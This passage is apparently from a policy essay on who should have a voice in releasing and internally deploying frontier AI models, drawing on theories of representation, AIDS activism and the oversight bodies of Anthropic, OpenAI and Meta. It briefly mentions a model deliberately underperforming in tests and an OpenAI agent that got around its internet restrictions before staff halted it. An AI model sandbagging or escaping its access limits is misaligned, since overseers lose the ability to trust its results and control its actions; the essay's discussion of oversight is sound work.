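There are good reasons to give outsiders less of a say over internal deployment than over public release. Internal deployment normally exposes fewer people, and the company can end it quickly. The owners' claim is also strongest while the model stays inside the company. Developers test many versions of a model, and outside organizations such as hospitals would not want to comment on each one.

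Outsiders get no direct benefit from an internal test, can't avoid it and usually don't know about it. The model versions a company tests internally may also be more dangerous than the one it eventually sells. AISI warns that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people misusing public models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses that the public doesn't see.

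I think the same grounds for having a voice should apply to internal use, but the procedure should be different. Outsiders could help set standing rules without knowing about any particular model. These rules could cover what an agent under test may reach on the internet, how soon a company must warn others when something goes wrong, and who pays for the repairs. A release raises further questions, such as who gets access first, and these need a separate hearing. Anyone harmed in the meantime should get prompt notice and a remedy, which are more useful to them than an invitation to the next consultation.

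### The case against a wider say

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections: this involvement does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the call. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

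The objection about legitimacy is most persuasive if only the power to give orders needs justifying. OpenAI gave Hugging Face no orders, but Hugging Face had an obvious interest in how OpenAI tested its agents.

Himmelreich has a good point about existing institutions. Parliaments, courts and agencies already have legal powers, and some can question a developer, as Australia's parliament did over Medicare. A new forum might duplicate their work or give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Austin would reply that companies are filling a gap left by Congress. Himmelreich could answer that Americans should fix their government, but this does little for the hospital in Kenya, whose staff can't vote in American elections.

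The burden of taking part in consultations is a serious problem, and it falls hardest on people with the strongest claims to a voice. A bank can send three lawyers, while a rural hospital may have one computer specialist with little time to spare. That is a reason to consult on fewer decisions, to pay participants for their time, and to make the developer investigate the effects on them before asking for their views, but it is a much weaker reason to consult nobody.

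Critics of participation also worry that the public lacks expertise, and on some questions it does. A hospital manager, for example, can't tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test. But an essay published by Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, argues that good decisions about AI need judgements about values as well as technical knowledge. They also need practical knowledge, such as the manager's knowledge of how long the hospital can run without its computers.

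Himmelreich seems right that participation is sometimes the wrong remedy. For example, a worker who loses a job needs an income more than a chance to participate in decisions about the next model.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratisation against eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Himmelreich, for example, objects to broad, direct participation in everything from design to deployment. His objection about cost, like other critics' worry about expertise, is much weaker against a narrower proposal, such as asking a few hospitals and software maintainers who should get access, and in what order, before a developer releases a model that can break into their systems.

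## What it takes to represent affected people

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. Before releasing a model that can break into computers, a developer might have time to consult five of them, and their views will have to stand for the rest. If the developer picks five it already knows, it will get some useful advice, but it is unclear in what sense they would represent anyone else.

### Four relations between a representative and a group

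Most discussions of representation start with Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the meanings she found in people's use of the word. A representative may be authorised by other people, answerable to them, similar to them, or acting for them.

A representative often has only some of these relations to the people affected. Suppose the developer offers hospitals one seat at its discussions. A delegate whom the hospitals elect is authorised, and she is also answerable if they can recall her or make her explain herself. A computer specialist from a small hospital is similar to the people at risk, because he does the same job on the same budget. A researcher who has campaigned for years for better hospital security acts for them, even if few hospitals have heard of her. Pitkin also described symbolic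 representation, in which people accept someone as standing for them, as hospitals might accept a famous surgeon who knows nothing about computers.

Pitkin thought similarity was a poor basis for choosing a representative because it doesn't make the representative accountable. The specialist from Montana could resemble his colleagues perfectly and still argue their case badly, and they could do nothing about it. In her view, representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them.

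People have long disagreed about how closely a representative should follow instructions. Suppose the hospitals tell their representative to demand a three-month delay, and she then sees confidential evidence that criminals will soon have a similar model anyway. A strict delegate would still demand the delay, whereas a trustee would use her own judgement. Pitkin thought both sides were partly right, and that a representative may depart from people's wishes but should not be persistently at odds with them. Much of the evidence on a new model arrives in the last few weeks before release, so the hospitals' representative needs some of a trustee's freedom and a way to explain herself to them afterwards.

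### When shared experience matters

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives similarity a larger role than Pitkin did. She argues that similarity is valuable in some circumstances and unnecessary in others, and that it can consist of shared experience as well as visible traits. For example, a legislator who has farmed resembles farmers in that respect.

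Her argument depends on what a representative has to do. A right-handed politician can represent left-handers perfectly well if he only has to vote and they will punish him at the next election for voting against them. But when representatives discuss an open question, such as how to design surgical instruments, a left-hander who has struggled with the existing ones will notice things that he would miss.

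Mansbridge identifies four situations in which disadvantaged groups gain from being represented by one of their own members. Such a representative improves discussion when the group distrusts outsiders or when its interests are not yet fully formed. The representative also helps when the group has historically been treated as unfit to rule, and when past discrimination makes its members doubt the institution's legitimacy.

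The point about unformed interests applies to almost every new frontier model. No hospital had a settled position on who should get Mythos Preview first, because none had faced the question. A lobbyist with written instructions would have had nothing to say on questions the instructions did not cover, but someone who had restored a hospital's computers after an attack could probably have worked out an answer.

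One such person may not be enough, although in theory a single member can contribute the missing facts. Mansbridge argues that lone members of a disadvantaged group hesitate to voice an unpopular view and have trouble convincing others that anyone else shares it. They also can't attend every subcommittee or convey the disagreements within their own group.

Relying on shared experience also has drawbacks. Treating one woman as the voice of women assumes that all women want the same things, and usually favours the better-off among them. People may also watch a representative less carefully because she is one of them, and she may not see representing them as her job. In the early 1970s New Hampshire's legislature had a higher share of women than any other state's, but most of those women told a researcher that they did not think of themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge adds in *Should Workers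 Represent Workers?* (2015) that attention to a legislator's background can distract voters from whether the legislator is able and willing to promote good policies.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

Many people who speak for others in public life hold no office. In *The representative claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) explains this by treating representation as a claim that an audience accepts or rejects. He also describes the claimant as helping to create the group. For example, a campaigner who says she speaks for "the volunteers who keep the internet running" is telling thousands of scattered programmers that they have something in common.

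Saward asks whether a person who claims to represent a group has ties to institutions that make her look authorised to speak, whether the group accepts her claim, and whether she appears independent of other interests. He doesn't treat the claim alone as enough to make her a representative. A security charity funded by a large AI investor would struggle to appear independent, however sincere its staff.

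The philosopher Wendy Salkin observes that an audience can make someone a representative by treating them as one, sometimes against their will. A developer does this if it invites one maintainer to a meeting and then reports that it consulted "the open-source community". Salkin would allow this only if it is reasonable to think that the maintainer knows enough, that she is willing, and that the group has authorised her or would do so. There must also be no unanswered objection to treating her this way. Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

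The power to remove unelected representatives is more important when secrecy limits their contact with the people they represent. Fossheim (2022), in *How can non-elected representatives secure democratic representation?*, found that the groups she studied mostly understood such representation as continuing contact between representatives and constituents, and didn't think sanctions were essential. That is plausible where the two sides can talk freely, but secrecy may prevent this contact in discussions of an unreleased model.

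### Conditions for a seat that represents

From these accounts we can derive six conditions for giving affected people a representative in a release decision:

1. A defined constituency. People must be able to tell whether they belong to it. "Licensed hospitals with fewer than 100 beds" passes and "civil society" doesn't.
2. Selection or removal. The constituency chooses the representative or can dismiss her.
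3. A duty to report back. She tells the constituency what she argued for and what happened, and answers its questions.
4. Access to the evidence. She sees what the decision-makers see, early enough to use it.
5. Pay and technical support. She can afford the time, and someone who does not work for the developer helps her to understand the evidence.
6. Power over the outcome. At a minimum, the developer must answer her objections before it acts. A vote, a right to delay the release or a veto would give her more.

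The first three requirements make her a representative, and the others make her role useful. The outside laboratories that tested Mythos Preview had evidence and expertise but no constituency. A well-chosen hospital delegate who first sees the system card on release day has a constituency but gets the evidence too late to influence the release decision.

The fifth condition is easy to underrate. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where recipients can understand and use it. A delegate who receives a 240-page system card three days before a meeting has only nominal transparency.

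### The likely candidates

No existing type of organisation meets all six conditions, but some start much closer than others:

| | Who authorised it | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | Founders and donors, sometimes dues-paying members | People with the same problem but different politics, or no time to join |
| Trade union | Workers, who elect its officers | Non-members, the self-employed, the unemployed, customers |
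| Patient or disability organisation | Its members, or else a board of doctors, relatives and donors | People who are undiagnosed, very ill or isolated |
| Professional body | Qualified practitioners | The people they treat or advise, and lower-paid colleagues |
| Local government | Local voters | Residents who can't vote, and everyone outside its borders |
| Indigenous institution | The people concerned, by custom or election | Dissenters, members who live elsewhere, peoples the state doesn't recognise |

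Advocacy groups are usually the quickest to respond and often know the most about AI. They are weak on selection and removal, because donors can withdraw their money but the people a group speaks for often can't dismiss anyone. Even groups with a good claim to speak for the disadvantaged may neglect the worst-off among them.

Unions have elected officers and bargaining experience, though only about one in ten American workers belongs to one. A nurses' union could describe what happens on a ward when the computers fail. But it would have a conflict of interest over whether to release a model that might replace some nurses.

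Patient and disability organisations differ most importantly in who runs them. The UN committee that monitors the disability rights convention distinguishes organisations *of* disabled people, which are led by disabled people and have a clear majority of disabled members, from organisations *for* disabled people. It wants governments to give priority to the first kind. A developer could easily apply the same test, and it would exclude some respected charities.

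Professional bodies can supply technical judgement, but they represent their members. A medical association, for example, represents doctors, whose interests overlap with those of patients on hospital security but diverge on who pays when a doctor follows bad advice from a model.

Local governments have the clearest mandate on this list. When a county runs a rural hospital, many of the hospital's patients can vote county officials out of office. However, voters did not elect those officials with AI in mind, and most of the officials have no staff who could assess a frontier model.

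For the hacking model, a reasonable choice would be a delegate elected by small hospitals and someone from a patient organisation who can object when patients' interests differ from the hospitals'. Neither could speak for the software maintainers, who would need their own seat.

### Free, prior and informed consent

International standards on Indigenous peoples go further than any of this. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples tells governments to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before approving a project that affects its land. "Free" means without pressure or bribes. "Prior" means before the approval, with enough time for the people to decide in its own way, and "informed" means that the people understands what the project will do. The government must deal with the people's own representative institutions, so it cannot choose a spokesman who is more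 likely to agree.

Consent is more demanding than the right to comment under the Aarhus Convention because people can refuse, though how often a refusal is final remains in dispute. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a binding treaty, forbids governments to relocate a people without its consent. For most projects, it requires governments to consult in order to obtain consent, which many of them read as a duty to try to obtain it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a stricter view in Saramaka People v. Suriname in 2007, holding that large projects with a major impact on the Saramaka people's territory required their consent.

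Nobody could apply this standard to every group a model release affects. Under the all-affected principle, those groups might include most of the world, and if each had a veto, no developer would release anything. A veto can also harm others, since a hospital that blocks a release can leave a software maintainer without a tool for finding flaws. The standard fits better where a developer wants something that belongs to a particular people, such as recordings of its language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech, built its own speech recognition tools and declined to give the recordings to outside companies. Developers have to get that kind of consent before training, months before anyone discusses a release.

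Even without granting a veto, a developer could adopt two parts of the standard by letting the affected group choose its own spokesperson and giving it enough time to deliberate in its own way.

### How AIDS activists got seats on research committees

American AIDS activists won nearly all of the conditions around 1990. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes their campaign in *Impure Science* (1996).

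In 1987 AZT was the only approved drug against the AIDS virus, and people with AIDS had little hope of living until the next one. That March, activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP). In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and demanded faster access to experimental drugs.

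Some of the AIDS activists had meanwhile started to study the research. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry, taught ACT UP members how clinical trials worked. Mark Harrington, who had no scientific training, compiled a glossary of the terms he didn't know. They read trial protocols, went to conferences and questioned sympathetic doctors. At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in 1989 they handed out their own plan for treatment research, and some of the government's statisticians found much of it sensible.

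Epstein argues that the activists gained credibility partly by learning the vocabulary and partly because they could claim to speak for patients, whose cooperation researchers needed. They also joined an existing dispute among experts over whether trial participants should be very uniform or resemble ordinary patients.

The activists' best argument was that the rules of many trials were cruel and also produced bad data, so fairer rules would make for better science. Many trials banned participants from taking other medicines, including some that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Desperate people joined anyway and broke the rules. Some had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting a placebo, and some shared their pills.

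Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for AIDS research, began to meet AIDS activists, and in 1989 he endorsed a plan to give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. The institute's network of trial researchers still met behind closed doors, and in May 1990 activists demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health to demand a place in it. That year the network opened its meetings and set up a community group whose members sat on its committees and later had votes on them.

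Activists got trials to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. They also pressed the FDA to approve drugs based on blood tests, without waiting for data on deaths, and the agency adopted rules for such accelerated approval in 1992.

The activists on the committees were mostly white, educated gay men. Women, people of colour and people who injected drugs had much less influence, although the epidemic was spreading among them. Until 1993 the official definition of AIDS omitted conditions such as invasive cervical cancer, so women dying of the disease could be refused benefits. Some women in ACT UP opposed a trial of AZT in pregnancy because they thought it put the baby's health ahead of the mother's, and they proposed suspending all meetings with officials for six months. The activists on the committees did not want to give up their access. In early 1992 several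 leading treatment activists left ACT UP and founded the Treatment Action Group, a smaller, invitation-only organisation.

Expertise had also distanced the activists from the people they spoke for. In 1993 a large European trial found that early treatment with AZT improved patients' blood counts without helping them live longer. The Treatment Action Group became more cautious about drug approvals based on blood tests, and in 1994 it asked the FDA for a bigger trial of a new drug, saquinavir. Other activists were furious. The group may have been right about the science, but patients who disagreed could not vote it out.

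Measured against the six conditions, the activists gained access to the evidence and real power, and they organised most of their own technical support. It remained unclear exactly whom they represented, and those people could not remove them. The activists had leverage that few people affected by AI share, because researchers could not run trials without patients, whereas a developer can release a model without any hospital's help. The volunteer maintainers have more leverage, since a programme to find software flaws does little good unless somebody repairs them.

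### How a seat fails

A seat is a token when the person in it cannot affect the result. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi separates attendance, voice and voting, and a developer can grant the first without the others. It can also put one patient on a panel of fifteen, where the patient may speak but the other members can always outvote them. The developer still gets a photograph and a line about consultation in the system card. This symbolic representation mostly benefits the developer, and it can leave hospitals worse off than having no seat, because the developer can answer criticism by pointing to their delegate.

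A broad confidentiality agreement can prevent a delegate from representing the hospitals properly, even if her seat is well designed, because she can't report back to them. If the agreement also forbids her to criticise the company, she can't resign in protest and say why.

Narrower terms would solve much of this. An agreement about a hacking model could cover specific technical details and expire once software makers have repaired the flaws. It could also leave the delegate free to say at any time whether she supported the release. The works council, which employees elect to deal with their employer, is a partial precedent in German law. Its members do council work on full pay. They must keep properly designated business secrets confidential but may discuss them with one another, so nobody has to form a judgement alone. When a council has to assess the use of AI, the law treats an outside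 expert as necessary, and the employer pays. But a works council represents only the company's own employees, and no comparable law covers the hospitals.

### Models without a fixed use

The AIDS activists knew which disease and drugs they were talking about, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use when its developer releases it. The same model may write discharge letters, screen job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software, and it will have some uses that nobody has thought of. The people affected by each use are scattered and mostly don't know one another, so they have no organisation that could choose a delegate.

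*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how developers of these models had sought outside input. Paid raters had compared pairs of answers, members of the public had voted on principles, and outside experts had tried to make models misbehave. Most of this remained consultation, because the developer decided what to do with the results. The paper describes a "participatory ceiling" that exists because companies have little incentive to share control and because a model meant for everyone gives people nothing specific to discuss. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether respect or clarity matters more in a language model.

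Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to happen closer to where models are used. Above the base model, or "foundation", they propose a "subfloor" of shared data, rules and audits for one sector, such as clinical care. Non-profits, unions or local governments would control this layer. Individual applications form the "surface", where the people affected could also decide not to use a model at all.

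One of their hypothetical cases is a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient organisations from different communities would pool recordings of their members' dialects and accents and name the risks to check, such as poor care for Black mothers. The shared model and audits would be available to every clinic, so none would have to repeat all the work. Each clinic's patients and staff would decide whether they wanted the tool.

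The proposal does much to solve the problem of scattered communities, because members of a sector can find one another. It is less effective for release decisions. A clinic that refuses a transcription tool protects its patients from that tool's mistakes, but a criminal can still use the same base model to steal their records. That harm doesn't depend on any decision made in the clinic's sector.

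Another of the paper's cases suggests a partial answer. Individual writers are unlikely to change how developers use their work, so a union such as the NewsGuild could collect their material and negotiate a licence for all of them. This would let the sector put pressure on the developer of the base model. A health-sector body could do the same and elect the hospitals' delegate for release decisions. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests could co-opt such bodies, that it might become unclear which layer is responsible for harm, and that the work takes time from people who have little to spare.

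### Barriers for community groups

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a "standing gap", the difference between the groups that an AI policy names and the people on the body that drafts it. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says that this creates no enforceable right. A developer's promise to consult communities has the same defect if only the developer can invoke it.

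The documents are another obstacle. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps lay people read AI legislation, and the federal bills in its collection average 136 pages. When 24 people tried it on two bills that were new to them, most of the changes they proposed raised useful questions about how the rules would apply in practice, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. But the participants rarely opened the passages that the system cited, so software may not replace an adviser who checks the text. A developer also shouldn't ask a model to play the part of a rural hospital, because the paper warns that model-generated perspectives can't represent the communities they name.

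In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving affected communities and other groups binding votes, and even vetoes, over high-risk uses of language models. They concede that they have no clear method for identifying community representatives or establishing their legitimacy, and that the process may cost more than many organisations can afford. Finding legitimate representatives is much harder for some groups than for others. Somebody could organise an election among licensed hospitals fairly quickly, because state health departments keep lists of them, but nobody has a list of the volunteers who maintain the world's software.

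## Company boards, trustees and outside advisers

Anthropic and OpenAI already have trustees, directors and advisers who are supposed to consider more than profit. The people affected by a release didn't elect them, so they don't represent hospitals or software maintainers in any strong sense. But some of them see evidence that a hospital's delegate would struggle to get, and one OpenAI committee has written authority to stop a release.

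These bodies differ most in their power:

| Power | Example | Who selects the members | Who can remove them | What they see, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | The company | The company | Whatever the company shows them, when it wants advice |
| Access to evidence | Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company, by agreement with an outside organisation | The company, by ending the agreement | On the companies' promise, what an employee sees, all year round |
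| Appointing directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not re-electing them | Regular briefings, and advance notice of a few major transactions |
| Stopping a release | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation | The same board | Results of safety tests, before major releases |

### Advice only

OpenAI set up a council on well-being in October 2025. Its eight researchers and clinicians advise the company on how its products affect people's mental health, and OpenAI stressed that it remains responsible for its own decisions. Anthropic has similar councils on economics and national security.

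A psychologist who privately warns a product team that a feature will harm lonely teenagers may well get it changed. But outsiders can't tell how often this happens. An adviser the company ignores can do little except resign or go to the press.

An outside advisory council can be fragile. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was due to meet four times that year. Its eight members included a philosopher, an economist, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

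The dispute was about who should be on the council. No constituency had chosen any of the eight members, so neither James nor the others could reply that they had a mandate. All the council's authority came from Google, which could withdraw it without asking anyone.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues record.

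This would be a big improvement on the invitation-only testing of Mythos Preview. An evaluator with permanent access could have been there in February and asked why the 24-hour hold was so short.

Evaluators who have access to a model may still need the company's permission to publish what they find. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. Such a requirement can keep the public from learning the results of even excellent work. A commercial evaluator that hoped to renew its contract would also have a reason to soften its criticism. METR relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. The September pledges were about access, so publication and payment depend on what each company agrees with its evaluators.

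Even on generous terms, evaluators can report a problem but can't stop a release. If an embedded evaluator concluded that a model was unsafe, the company could still release it the next day. The risk of a damning report might well deter the company, but it faces much the same risk from a journalist with a good source.

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic repeated the commitment in the papers for its stock market listing. Zvi also reads the papers as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. At least one result had been published by November. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This finding is important for judging whether anyone can keep up with the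 company, but it doesn't show whether any particular model was ready for release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

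The committee changes little for OpenAI, which already had one. Anthropic's listing papers also describe a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names that committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

The auditor could matter more, but an AI auditor would lack much of the support that financial auditors have. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, who checks the accounts against published standards, and a public board inspects the auditor's work. If the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, the company is in serious trouble with investors and the regulator. An AI auditor would have to check a safety framework that the company wrote itself, often in vague terms. The accord also sets no penalty for failing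 the audit.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital harmed by a Claude model could not bring such a case unless it owned enough Anthropic stock.

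Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust with places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company's success. They hold one special share, which they use to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and they also advise the board and management.

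Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

For a long time outsiders knew little else about the Trust. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, pointed out that the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might restrict the trustees' choice of directors. Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the Trust can object through its directors.

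One of the four board seats that the Trust fills had been vacant since May, as loops also noticed. Narasimhan had joined the board only in mid-April, so the Trust's appointees seem to have formed a majority for just a few weeks. From May until at least early October, the board had three Trust appointees and three other directors, and Amodei could break a tie. Anthropic released Fable 5 during that period. The vacancy may have made no difference, because the board doesn't normally approve releases, but the trustees were slow to use their main power, which is appointing directors.

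### What the listing papers revealed

Anthropic filed its IPO papers publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. The papers showed how the Trust shares power with the company's seven founders. A company called Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders direct Founder LLC by majority vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes the result as four directors for the Trust and three for the founders.

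The Trust nominates the director for the fourth seat but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of an Associated Press story. The founders will probably control that committee, and Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on it. If this account is right, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

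According to NPR, the founders can also abolish the Trust if all seven agree and shareholders with voting rights approve by majority vote. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, imagines a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. The founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Abolishing the Trust would be hard because a single founder could block it, but trustees who know it is possible may be careful about which decisions they contest.

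*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) suggests that the Trust can technically stop a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, says that the Trust can block important decisions. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

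The main exception is in Anthropic's own safety policy, which requires the Trust's prior approval in one narrow case, but the company can rewrite that policy. Otherwise the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some of them and hope the new board overruled management. That could easily take longer than the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement.

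Critics doubt that the Trust will do much. Tangermann quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who does not have "strong hopes" for it now that Anthropic is a public company. Zvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The structure does protect Anthropic's leaders from investors who want faster releases. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis compares Anthropic with Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors thought it was worth, their duty to shareholders pushed them to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can take more into account. If Amodei wants to delay a model at great cost, ordinary shareholders can't vote him out.

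They can't vote him out for releasing a model too early, either. The experts Ortutay spoke to also say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. So the arrangement gives the founders much freedom to be careful, but relies on them to choose to be.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases. The board created the committee in May 2024 and included Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Management briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until management has dealt with its concerns.

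In 2025 this power gained some outside backing. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which it could not easily do over the opposition of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October they let the plan go ahead on certain conditions:

- The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
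- The committee can demand safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can observe the company's board meetings and see its safety information.

The committee has clearer authority than any other body in this section. Two elected officials can also object if OpenAI breaks the conditions, so its promise is harder to rewrite than a safety framework. But the committee's independence is limited. When the agreement took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the conditions required only one more such director within a year.

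Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Press accounts of the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra don't say who decided, so the committee may have stopped that release or only been told about it. There is no documented case of such an intervention at Anthropic either.

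The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would require OpenAI to publish how many releases the committee has delayed, which it could do without revealing any secrets.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT in 2022. Around the same time, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up for such decisions.

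In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him but couldn't enforce their decision. Anthropic's trustees might have the same trouble if they tried to delay an important model, since the company's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR.

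### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside body with binding power over a technology company, though it reviews decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI releases. It took its first cases in 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it select the other founding members. The company funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not because Meta dislikes a ruling.

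If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy, the Board can only make recommendations, to which Meta must reply. In a 2023 case, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video. The Board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

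The Board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them, but this rate is a poor guide to how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picks difficult cases. By late 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had implemented about three quarters of them fully or partly, or had reported progress. That is a respectable share for advice, though "progress" is a vague category.

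Meta's Oversight Board had much less influence over major policy changes in January 2025, when the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without consulting the Board first. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

Releasing a frontier model is much more like that change of policy than a dispute over one post, but an AI company could copy the Board for narrower decisions. For example, if a developer gave fifty firms access to a model and turned down a hospital, an outside panel could hear the hospital's appeal and make a binding ruling within days. The developer would still decide whether to restrict the model at all.

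### The case for insiders

There are good reasons to give insiders the first say over a release. Evidence changes daily in the last weeks before launch, and a committee that already knows the company can meet the same evening to review it. When OpenAI's agent got around its internet restrictions in September, staff stopped the run in a few hours, which no outside body could have done.

Insiders can call the engineers who ran a test and ask what went wrong. Directors and trustees are few and have a legal duty of confidentiality, so they can look at unrepaired software flaws with little risk of a leak. They can also intervene during training or internal deployment, before most outsiders know the model exists.

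This argument strongly supports having a body like OpenAI's committee, but does little to justify letting it work without an outside check. The committee can keep a software flaw confidential and still disclose how often it has said no. Close contact with a company can also narrow people's views. HeadTopics relays a warning from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University that someone immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

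OpenAI's committee formally meets all four conditions of accountability, but the public can't see whether it meets them in practice. Anthropic's Trust can impose consequences only slowly, through the directors, and the trustees answer mainly to one another.

Unlike the public, insiders take part while the decision is still open. Affected people have a part in it only if somebody speaks for them. Anthropic says its arrangements take account of "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But those people cannot choose or dismiss a trustee, or require a report. In Pitkin's terms, the trustees may act for them, but are neither authorised by them nor answerable to them.

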